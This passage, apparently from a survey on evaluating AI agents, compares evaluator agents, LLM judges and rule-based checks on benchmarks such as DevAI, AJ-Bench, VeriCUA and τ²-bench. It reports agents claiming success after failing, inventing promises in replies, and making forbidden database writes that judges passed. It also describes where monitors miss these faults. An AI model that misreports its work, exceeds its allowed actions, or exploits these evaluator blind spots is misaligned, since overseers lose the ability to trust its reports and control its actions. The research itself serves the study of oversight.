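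| Evaluator agent, without the trajectory | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Judge, with the trajectory | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Evaluator agent, with the trajectory | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| One expert, on average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority vote of the three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The judge's 84.2 per cent for MetaGPT is less impressive because MetaGPT met few requirements, so a judge could do well by rejecting nearly everything. On OpenHands, most of the evaluator agent's advantage came from finding and reading files. With the "ask" module alone, it agreed with the experts 65 per cent of the time. Adding the graph raised agreement to 76 per cent, then adding the ability to read files raised it to 82 per cent, and adding the ability to locate the right ones raised it to 90 per cent.

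The evaluator agent did about as well as a single expert, although the comparison favoured the experts because each had helped to form the consensus. A majority vote of the experts was clearly better. Small errors in judging requirements had a larger effect on the results for whole tasks. The evaluator agent judged that GPT-Pilot had solved three of the 55 tasks, while the experts credited it with one.

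The experts spent 86.5 hours on the work, which would cost $1,297.50 at $15 an hour. The evaluator agent took about two hours and cost $30.58. The plain judge took 11 minutes but cost almost as much ($29.63), because it had no modules to select what to read.

DevAI covers only one kind of work. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) also criticises it for focusing on whether programs run and produce correctly formatted output, without assessing overall engineering quality.

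### AJ-Bench

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests evaluator agents on a wider range of work. It has 516 labelled trajectories from 155 tasks in web search, data systems (files and Postgres databases) and office software (slides, documents and spreadsheets).

For search tasks, the evaluator opens web pages. When one agent claimed that a film had opened on the same day in China and the United States, the evaluator visited the box-office pages the agent had cited and confirmed the date. For the other tasks, a program replays the agent's recorded actions in a separate environment to reproduce the final state, which the evaluator can inspect with 14 tools for files, 9 for databases or 15 for office software. Replay works only if the same actions always lead to the same result, so Shi and colleagues left out office tasks with unstable final states.

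Tools raised the average F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so a stronger model can partly make up for not having them.

F1 doesn't show which errors the tools removed. DeepSeek-V3.2's false-pass rate (the share of bad runs it accepted) and false-fail rate (the share of good runs it rejected) changed as follows.

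| Type of task | False-pass rate, without → with tools | False-fail rate, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Deep search (several linked steps) | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Wide search (many items) | 44% → 41% | 30% → 17% |
| Files | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Databases | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| Slides | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Documents | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

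Tools helped this evaluator recognise good runs much more than they helped it catch bad ones, and on deep search it accepted more bad runs with tools than without them. Even with tools, it accepted more than half of the bad database runs. The published rates imply that 47 of the 100 database runs were good, so an evaluator that accepted every run would have an F1 score of 63.9. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 72.7 and GPT-5 mini only 67.3.

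Shi and colleagues also sorted the errors of DeepSeek-V3.2 by cause. The model almost never chose the wrong tool. More often it failed to call a tool it needed, which accounted for up to 27 per cent of errors, depending on the type of task. Most errors came later, when it misread a tool's output or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence.

In one case, an agent had to fix a bug in a program but changed an unrelated line. The evaluator read the whole file but focused on the agent's change and never examined the faulty line. In another, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder but left one copy of each in place. The evaluator found all seven pairs and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but then accepted the agent's reading as "defensible".

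Some evaluators got worse with tools on some tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on wide search and slides, but its F1 score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. When Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini in a different agent framework, it scored 51.1 on wide search with tools, compared with 60.8 for the plain judge. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 with medium reasoning and 73.8 with high.

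### Verifying work on a computer

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built an evaluator agent for agents that operate phones and computers. After a run ends, it works through these steps:

1. It explores the device to find the relevant apps, folders and database tables.
2. It writes a rubric from the user's instruction and what it has found, and marks each requirement as mandatory or optional.
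3. It checks each requirement, where possible through two different sources, such as a file and a settings menu.
4. A program marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. One observation of stored data is enough for "met", while "unmet" needs two refutations from separate checks.
5. The run passes if it meets every mandatory requirement and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise the evaluator abstains.

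The evaluator can use the agent's claim to have finished as a hint about where to look, but never as proof. In one task, a user wanted one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. An ordinary judge and a program that a model had written for the task both passed the run. VeriCUA checked the phone's media store, found the extra clips and rejected the run.

Sun and colleagues compared the three evaluators with the official checks of AndroidWorld (phone tasks), OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) and ScienceBoard (scientific software). Each cell below gives the false-pass rate, then the false-fail rate. An abstention counts as a fail.

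| Evaluator | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads the final screenshot | 15% / 30% | 28% / 25% | 25% / 40% |
| Program written by a model | 17% / 15% | 26% / 22% | 22% / 28% |
| VeriCUA | 8% / 12% | 14% / 29% | 5% / 40% |

VeriCUA had the fewest false passes in every environment, but on OSWorld and ScienceBoard it failed more good runs than the written program did. Many of these failures were abstentions. VeriCUA gave no verdict on 18 to 30 per cent of runs, and was right on 89 to 95 per cent of the rest. The judge was a weak baseline because it had only the instruction and one screenshot.

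The official checks are sometimes wrong too. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes on OSWorld to errors in the official check, which had failed successful runs. Removing those 18 would lower VeriCUA's false-pass rate on OSWorld from 14 to about 5 per cent.

Two further comparisons show that VeriCUA relies heavily on access to stored data. On AndroidWorld, a version that could only see the screen reached a verdict on 45 per cent of runs. Letting it read files and databases raised this to 82 per cent without adding any false passes. Sun and colleagues also tested VeriCUA on recordings, where it could choose which frames to examine but couldn't query the device. It was right on 87.2 per cent of 1,019 recorded runs, compared with 87.0 per cent for a single request to the same model. Searching the frames did help on the 284 hardest recordings, raising accuracy from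 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

The judge that did worse than programmed checks in *OpenComputer* had the same limitation, although it could request more screenshots. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) found that access to the environment helped with criteria about state that the agent's tools had changed. Access alone wasn't enough for tracing a value through several files.

VeriCUA's rubrics cover only the end state, so it would pass an agent that skipped the kettle shop's eligibility check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that investigates both the state and the record of the run. It relies on a claim only after checking it against its source, and attaches the supporting evidence to each verdict. The paper compares five evaluators, each run with eight models, on 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100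 runs by personal assistants. SAURON had the highest F1 score with every model.

### Finding the important parts of a long run

These evaluators start with a task and decide whether the agent completed it, but reviewers of a very long run may first need to find out what the agent did. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that puts a whole run on one timeline. A program extracts recorded facts, such as token counts and messages from people. Language models add labels for what the agent was doing, such as "debugging" or "writing up". A reviewer can follow each label back to the part of the transcript it describes.

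Pilditch and colleagues tried the tool on a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a machine-learning paper. Sub-agents produced 89 per cent of the run's tokens, which totalled about 13 million. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs received the label "hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the labelling may have missed some, because each output could have only one label. A reviewer can't tell which from the timeline alone, but can use it to find the passages to read.

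Claude Opus 4.7 also assigned the labels. It labelled each output five times and gave the same label every time for 82 per cent of them. Pilditch and colleagues point out that this consistency doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake. Checking whether they are correct would require independent labels from people.

They also looked for evidence outside the transcript by searching three registries of publications for the agent's 46 references. They could not confirm 18 of them, compared with 4 of 69 in a paper by human researchers on the same question. The search gives a reviewer a short list of references to check, though a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference.

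Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, also uses language models to search transcripts and lead reviewers to the relevant passages. It is more interactive than Transect, which applies a reusable set of categories and settings to many runs. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) used Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. In Transluce's own runs, the gap was 11.4 points.

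Docent compared failed runs by one model with successful runs by the other on the same tasks. In under an hour, it pointed to timeouts as a likely cause. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49 per cent of its runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29 per cent, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, GPT-5.1 Codex was 7 points ahead. That comparison excludes many slow tasks, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.1 Codex would lead on the whole benchmark without a limit.

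### Objections to evaluator agents

An evaluator that can act may alter what it is supposed to inspect. For example, calling a refund tool to see whether it works could pay the customer a second time. In a simulated environment, the tester can easily prevent this by giving the evaluator a copy. VeriCUA works on a saved snapshot of the phone, which takes about 15 seconds to restore. It can use only a fixed list of reading commands, and a program compares fingerprints of the relevant data from before and after the checks. Reading the phone's clipboard still disturbs the screen, so VeriCUA does this last. Outside a simulation, a tester often can't copy the environment, for example when the agent has worked on a live website.

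The evaluator may also share the agent's blind spots. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the chance of a false pass as

Pr(false pass) = Pr(agent is wrong) × Pr(evaluator accepts, given that the agent is wrong)

If the refund agent is wrong in 20 per cent of runs and the evaluator accepts a tenth of those runs, false passes make up 2 per cent of all runs. But suppose half of the agent's mistakes come from an outdated copy of the refund rules, and the evaluator reads the same copy. It will accept all of those mistakes and a tenth of the others, so false passes rise to 10 + 1 = 11 per cent of all runs.

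Using a different model as the evaluator is a common remedy, but it helps only if the two models make different mistakes. A different model would still be wrong if it read the same outdated rules. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore recommends measuring the overlap in errors, and argues that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the agent didn't use. Sun and colleagues' results fit this argument. Gemini 3 Flash powered both the agents and VeriCUA in their live tests, yet VeriCUA rejected about 80 per cent of the agents' false claims to have finished. New evidence helps less when the evaluator misunderstands the task, as with the duplicate files.

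Testers can also combine evaluators that check for different faults. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a computer-use agent whose developers filter its training runs with three evaluators. One, the Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues, checks whether the agent did the task correctly. The other two check whether it worked efficiently and whether it consulted the user before critical steps.

Cost is one objection to evaluator agents, though evaluating a run doesn't always cost as much as the run. Running one programming system on DevAI cost about $210 on average, roughly seven times as much as running the evaluator agent. VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds for each AndroidWorld run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the written program. On recordings, VeriCUA used 150,000 to 378,000 tokens per run, while three ordinary judges together used 25,000 to 61,000. A tester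 can save money by reusing checks when an agent repeats a task, or by sending an evaluator agent only the runs on which cheaper judges disagree. The second method misses any run that all the cheaper judges get wrong in the same way.

Finally, an evaluator agent's verdicts also need checking. Using a third agent leaves the same problem, since someone would then have to check that agent. However, checking a verdict can be much easier than reaching it. If the evaluator marks the kettle refund as a failure and attaches its query and the result, "$4", a person can confirm the verdict in seconds. A pass is harder to confirm because the person also has to consider what the evaluator didn't look at.

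As with a judge, people can measure an evaluator agent's errors by labelling a sample of runs, but the labellers make mistakes too. Rosset and colleagues had people judge web runs and then showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning. The people changed 16.6 per cent of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly all from success to failure, after the verifier pointed out a fault they had missed. Labellers should therefore record their verdicts before they see the evaluator's, so that they can use its evidence to find their own mistakes and still have independent labels for measuring its errors.

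## Testing the evaluators

### Reliability and validity

The easiest way to test a judge is to run it twice on the same transcripts and count how often the two verdicts match. This measures reliability but not validity, which is whether the verdicts are right. For example, a judge that passed every transcript would be perfectly reliable but would never catch a fault.

When Norman and colleagues had models pick the better of two answers, they found that some judges were highly reliable but biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability score in the study, 0.992 out of 1, but its choices depended on the order of the answers. Repeating each comparison in the same order would not have revealed this bias. When the researchers showed the model every pair in both orders, the first answer's share of wins was 19 points away from the 50 per cent expected from an unbiased judge.

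High recall can mislead in a similar way. Recall here is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. A judge that flags every run has a recall of 100 per cent. If 300 of 400 runs are faulty, it also has a precision of 75 per cent and an F1 score of 0.86, which looks respectable. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B that came close to this. It flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 good ones, and had a recall of 99 per cent. A tester therefore also needs to know how often a judge flags good runs.

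### Planting faults in correct runs

Human labels can identify faulty runs, but people disagree about some runs. Mohammadi avoids this problem by planting faults in correct runs, so the tester knows which runs are faulty and at which step.

The runs take place at a simulated support desk that works much like the kettle shop. A script produces a correct run, which has six steps: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, check eligibility, refund the authorised amount or hand the case to a person, and reply. A refund is due in two scenarios, either in full or minus a restocking fee. No refund is due in the other four, because the time limit has passed, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else or the customer has already had a refund.

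The desk permits rule-breaking. Its refund tool pays out even if nobody has checked the order's eligibility, as a real payment system would. If the tool blocked such refunds, the test couldn't include a refund that skipped the check.

To plant a fault, a program changes one step in a correct run and then executes the new list of calls in a fresh copy of the environment, so the tool results are what the environment would return for those calls.

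| Planted fault | Change to the run | Reply changes? | Right refund or handover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | Yes |
| Invented argument | Asks for the policy on a made-up product | No | Yes |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | No | Only if no fee applies |
| Ignored result | Refunds the full price although the check authorised less | No | No |
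| Early stop | Stops before the refund or handover and sends a holding message | Yes | No |
| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply | Yes | Yes |

With 50 runs for each fault and 100 clean runs, the set has 400 trajectories.

### Paired discrimination

Each faulty run has a clean run it came from, which can serve as its control. Paired discrimination, written Δ, compares the two:

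Δ = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the clean runs they came from

Suppose a judge flags 40 of 50 kettle refunds in which the agent skipped the eligibility check, a recall of 80 per cent. If it also flags 38 of the 50 clean versions, Δ is only 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04, because it flags clean runs almost as often as flawed ones. A perfect judge has a Δ of 1, and a judge that flags everything has a Δ of 0.

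Mohammadi tested two judges built on the same model, Qwen2.5 14B. One read only the customer's request and the agent's reply. The other read every step and had instructions to check each one against the procedure. (Δ covers the 251 faulty runs whose clean versions were among the 100.)

| Planted fault | Reply only: recall | Reply only: Δ | Every step: recall | Every step: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
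| Wrong tool | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Invented argument | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Skipped check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Ignored result | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge got the same text for the faulty run as for the clean one and couldn't have detected any of them. Yet a tester who looked only at recall would conclude that it catches three quarters of skipped checks.

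The judge's recall varied from 34 to 76 per cent because of where the faults were. It tended to flag replies that announced a refund, including 23 of the 34 clean ones. Skipped checks and ignored results can occur only where a refund is due, so they occurred in runs that the judge tended to flag anyway. When Mohammadi later ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the four faults fell to between 20 and 26 per cent, and Δ was again zero.

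Separating the faults by their consequences doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84 per cent of runs with the wrong refund or handover and 45 per cent of faulty runs with the right one. The paired figures are 0.39 and 0.05, and they come entirely from the two faults that change the reply, so the gap doesn't show that the judge can detect a bad outcome when the reply is unchanged.

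### Evidence and instructions

The judge that read every step flagged all 200 runs with the first four faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, however, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6 per cent. At that rate, if one run in 20 were faulty, only 55 per cent of the judge's flags would be correct.

The two judges differed in both their instructions and the evidence they saw. Mohammadi separated the effects of instructions and evidence in a second experiment, which raised the number of clean runs to 141 so that each fault had a matching clean run.

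| The judge reads | Its instructions | Δ on the first four faults | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Judge the reply | 0.00 | 23% |
| Reply | Check each step | −0.01 | 16% |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 | 0% |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 | 0% |

A judge that can't see an agent's steps can't check them, whatever its instructions. When the judge had the steps but was asked only about the reply, it still flagged all 100 runs with a skipped check or a wrong refund. It missed many subtler faults, flagging 32 of 50 invented arguments and only 6 of 50 wrong tools. A tester who gives a judge the whole transcript should also tell it to check the steps.

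### Invented promises

The judge read every step but still didn't check the reply. It caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. Eight of those it caught were the same sentence about a voucher, which it flagged every time. It flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 runs.

In one missed case, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the run. The judge found each of the six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge's explanation mentioned the invented claim and accepted it, so these misses weren't oversights.

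Asking the same model three times and taking a majority vote tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those runs the model did not flag the promise in any of its three verdicts.

With only four invented sentences, the exact rate means little. A separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tool results might work better, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

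### A rule that fits the test too well

Mohammadi also tested a program with eight fixed rules, such as "no refund without a passed eligibility check". It caught every invented argument, skipped check, ignored result and early stop, and flagged no clean run. It missed every wrong tool because no rule required the agent to read the policy, and it missed every invented promise because no rule checked the text of the reply.

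A ninth rule, added afterwards, requires the steps to come in the script's order. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and raised no false alarms on the clean runs, but this was an easy test because every clean run follows the same script. Mohammadi then had an agent built on Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests. Of these runs, 47 passed the original rules and a check of the outcome, but the ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47. In 25 of the flagged runs the agent handed the case over more than once, in 17 it handed the case over without an eligibility check, and in 2 it verified the customer twice. Some runs are counted in more than one of these groups.

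A looser version of the rule that allowed extra steps still flagged the 17 runs without an eligibility check. The desk's procedure requires that check "before moving any money", and a handover doesn't move any, so it is debatable whether those agents did anything wrong. The rule has the same weakness as a reference trajectory that is stricter than the task.

### The same test on medical records

The problem extends beyond refunds. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 faults in runs by agents that work with simulated patient records, such as orders for the wrong patient or doses ten times too high. Six judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56 per cent of the correct runs, and their Δ was about zero. Δ rose to 0.75 when the judges saw the full trajectory. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as adding a zero after a decimal, to check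 whether the judges were reacting to any change in a run. These edits made little difference.

Judges had the most trouble with values the agent had misreported, where Δ was only 0.45 even with the full trajectory. Ghafouri read 40 of the judges' explanations for passing runs. In nine, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the patient's record but still called the run safe. Ghafouri also found that an agent's stated reasoning can sway a judge.

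Faults are probably much rarer in practice than in these test sets, so even a low rate of false alarms could make many warnings wrong. If 1 per cent of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. At 5 per cent, the share would be 63 per cent.

Different evaluators missed different faults. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A program that checked the steps caught all 38 but missed all 60 orders with the wrong medical code. A majority vote of the judges caught those orders. Together, the program and the vote caught 97 per cent of the planted faults. This test can't show how many good runs the program would reject, because Ghafouri used only clean runs that the program had already passed.

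### Forbidden writes to a database

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examines faults that agents made on their own. In one run, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The rules don't allow it, but the agent cancels the reservation anyway. The conversation ends politely, and a judge that reads the transcript passes the run. τ²-bench's own check fails it because the database is in the wrong state.

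Im collected 2,160 runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and had a judge built on GPT-4.1-mini read each one twice. The judge's two verdicts matched on 98.2 per cent of runs, but the judge agreed with the end-state check on only 56.2 per cent. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the end-state check, and rejected only 17 of the runs that passed it.

These counts imply that the judge passed about 96 per cent of all runs. A judge that passed every run would have agreed with the end-state check nearly as often, 53.4 per cent of the time. Agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's κ) is only about 0.07.

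An end-state check can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes, in which the agent changed the database when it shouldn't have. The judge passed all 11, even when its prompt included the airline's or shop's rules. It passed 10 when it had the complete transcript instead of a shortened one.

A very simple check caught all of them. It compares two facts about each run.

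| | The agent changed the database | The agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The task calls for a change | Pass | Fail |
| The task calls for no change | Fail | Pass |

The perfect score on forbidden writes is weak evidence that the check works, because Im counted a run as a forbidden write only if the benchmark expected no change and one occurred, which is exactly the condition the check tests. The whole labelled sample is a fairer test. It includes 53 runs in which the agent wrongly changed the database or wrongly left it alone, and 55 that were correct in every respect. The last column is the flag rate on the bad runs minus the flag rate on the good ones. Δ is calculated the same way, but from paired runs.

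| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions flagged (of 53) | Good runs flagged (of 55) | Difference in flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the rules | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 with the rules | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the rules | 0 | 51 | 40 | 0.23 |
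| Simple write check | 0 | 24 | 2 | 0.42 |
| End-state check | 0 | 40 | 9 | 0.59 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than the older models and about as good as the simple check. Giving it the rules eliminated its false passes on forbidden writes, which makes it look perfect in the first column, but this was mainly because it then flagged nearly everything.

The simple check ignores what the agent wrote, so in the kettle shop it would pass a refund of $400. It missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

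The check also requires information about whether each task calls for a change. A benchmark's annotations provide this. Im suggests that a company could specify it for each type of request, but the type alone isn't always enough. A refund request calls for a payment on day 12 but a refusal on day 45, so a person or system has to apply the rules to the case before the check can run.

No evaluator did well at judging whether the agent had followed the rules. The evaluators agreed with the human labels on 60 to 67 per cent of runs, weighted to represent all 2,160, while always answering "yes" would have scored 69 per cent. The labels are less reliable on this question. The two annotators agreed on 65 per cent of runs at first and on 74 per cent after settling on a common criterion, with a κ of only 0.31.

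An evaluator can also fail because of the program that prepares its input. In some of Im's runs, a model had to approve each write before it happened. In one run, the model rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status was at character 950 of a tool result, but the program had kept only the first 800.

### Failed runs that claim success

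The judge in Im's study passed a forbidden action after a polite conversation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested whether judges could tell real successes from failed runs in which the agent claims to have finished. It used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several prompts. The highest AUROC on τ²-bench was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. Providing the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't raise the highest score.

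The judges seemed to rely on the agent's own account of the run. The study paired failed runs in which the agent admitted failure with failed runs in which it claimed success. In 70 to 82 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and prompt, the judges rated the run in which the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed.

A simple classifier based on words and word pairs in the transcript did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. If people had time to review a tenth of all runs, the runs flagged by the classifier would include 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. However, half of the classifier's warnings would be false alarms. It also needs labelled runs from the same kind of work. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, its average AUROC was at most about 0.70.

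The study reports an even larger gap on AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps, where the best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95. This comparison is unfair to the judges because it included only failed runs. The agent claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half, and the judges had to say whether it had completed its task. The right answer was "no" every time, so a perfect judge would have scored 0.5.

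The τ²-bench result is sounder, but its models are old and its failures were chosen because they look like successes. Some newer judges score above 0.93 on AgentRewardBench, but that benchmark also contains more obvious failures, so comparing the two results doesn't measure how much judges have improved.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Software testers faced this question long before language-model agents existed. They often measure a set of tests by planting small faults, called mutants, in a program and counting how many the tests catch. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared such mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Tests that caught more mutants tended to catch more of the real faults. But Just and colleagues also found inherent limitations in the method, and a correlation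 doesn't mean the two detection rates are equal.

The mix of faults that agents produce themselves can be very different from a planted mix. Mohammadi planted six types of fault in equal numbers, but when a model ran the support desk, the fixed rules and the outcome check found faults in 13 of its 60 runs, and in all 13 the model had stopped early. These checks can't detect wrong tools or invented promises, so there may have been more faults. *DataTrace* compared planted faults in company data with 10 real incidents. The two sets shared no families of fault, since almost all the real incidents were mistakes in a calculation's logic that produced no error message. Three models ranked in the same order on both sets, but their scores differed, with GPT-5 finding the cause of 43 per cent of the planted faults and 70 per cent of the real ones. That comparison tests agents rather than evaluators,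 and three models are too few to establish that rankings carry over.

Weighting each type of fault by how often it occurs naturally would have failed to correct for the mix of faults at the support desk. The judge that checked each step caught 44 of 50 planted early stops, which predicts a recall of 88 per cent on early stops, but it caught only 6 of the 13 natural ones. Every planted early stop ended with the message "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which makes the fault easy to spot. In the seven natural cases that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped and sent a reply that read like a resolution.

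Thirteen runs are a small sample, and the same model was both agent and judge. Even so, the planted faults were much easier to spot than natural faults of the same type. A planted fault that a judge misses is good evidence of a blind spot, but a high detection rate on planted faults is weak evidence about natural ones until the tester has compared the two. Testers can also model new planted faults on the natural faults the judge missed. Here, a planted fault in which the agent stops after the order lookup and sends a confident reply would have exposed the weakness.

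## From many runs to one score

Even a perfect evaluator can judge only the run it is given, and the same agent may act differently the next time it attempts the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much this affects success rates. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the code that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Each of these 12 agents attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times. Most papers report results from only one attempt per task. In this study, the success rate from a single round varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points for the same agent, depending on which round was used.

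The variation persisted at a temperature of zero, which should make a model always pick the most likely word. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change which word ranks first when two are almost equally likely. In one pair of runs at this setting, the agent wrote the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought differently. In one run it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task. The setting can also change the measured success rate, which fell from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent for the model DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold.

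Simulated users also add variation. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed and found that results depended on which model simulated the user. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs.

Changes to the environment or the instructions also affect how consistently an agent succeeds. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, made cosmetic changes to the simulated computers in OSWorld. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2 to 55.7 per cent. Rewriting the instructions to make the success criteria explicit raised GPT-5's share from 45.4 to 57.6 per cent. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from unclear instructions, although the rewriters had read the evaluation scripts and may have made the tasks easier.

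### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Two measures summarise repeated runs of a task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If a single run succeeds with probability ρ, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ and pass^k = ρᵏ

The tester doesn't know ρ and has to estimate both from n runs, of which c succeeded. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the unbiased estimators are

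pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent attempts the kettle refund eight times and succeeds six times. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight runs. At least one run succeeds in 27 of those pairs, so the estimate of pass@2 is 27/28, or 0.96. Both runs succeed in 15 pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54.

Putting the observed success rate of 0.75 straight into the first formulas gives biased estimates of 0.94 and 0.56, because it in effect lets a run form a pair with itself. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this method underestimates pass@k, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) showed that it overestimates pass^k. The error can be large with few runs. If an agent completes a task half the time and the tester runs it twice, the observed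 rate is 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average of its square is 0.375, while the true pass^2 is 0.25.

The n runs must be separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises setting n to the number of test cases for a single program. A program that passed six of its eight tests would then have a pass@2 of 0.96, even though it was the only attempt and it failed. Scores with partial credit also need a pass threshold. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), moving the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 or 0.80 barely changed the ranking by pass^3, but moving it to 0.90 lowered the rank correlation with the original ranking to 0.74.

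pass@k makes sense for code when tests can pick out the good attempt. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where every attempt can have real effects, such as issuing a refund, so a shop can't run several and keep only the best.

### The same average from different agents

To score a whole benchmark, a tester calculates each measure for each task, then averages across tasks. Two agents with the same average success can then get very different scores.

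| Agent | Average success | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every task succeeds half the time | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| B: half the tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If μ is the average success probability over tasks and τ² is its variance across tasks, the benchmark's pass^2 is μ² + τ². Both agents have a μ² of 0.25, but τ² is 0 for agent A and 0.25 for agent B. Agent A might fail on any request, but a shop could use agent B for the requests it can handle and send the others to people, provided the shop can tell them apart in advance.

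Several studies from 2026 report these measures. *ORAgentBench* (2026), the source of the last row below, sets agents planning and optimisation problems.

| Agent and benchmark | k | Average success | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, ThinkingBox | 20 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3, ThinkingBox | 20 | 57.4% | – | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ThinkingBox | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
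| GPT-5 with Agent S3, OSWorld | 10 | – | about 78% | about 36% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
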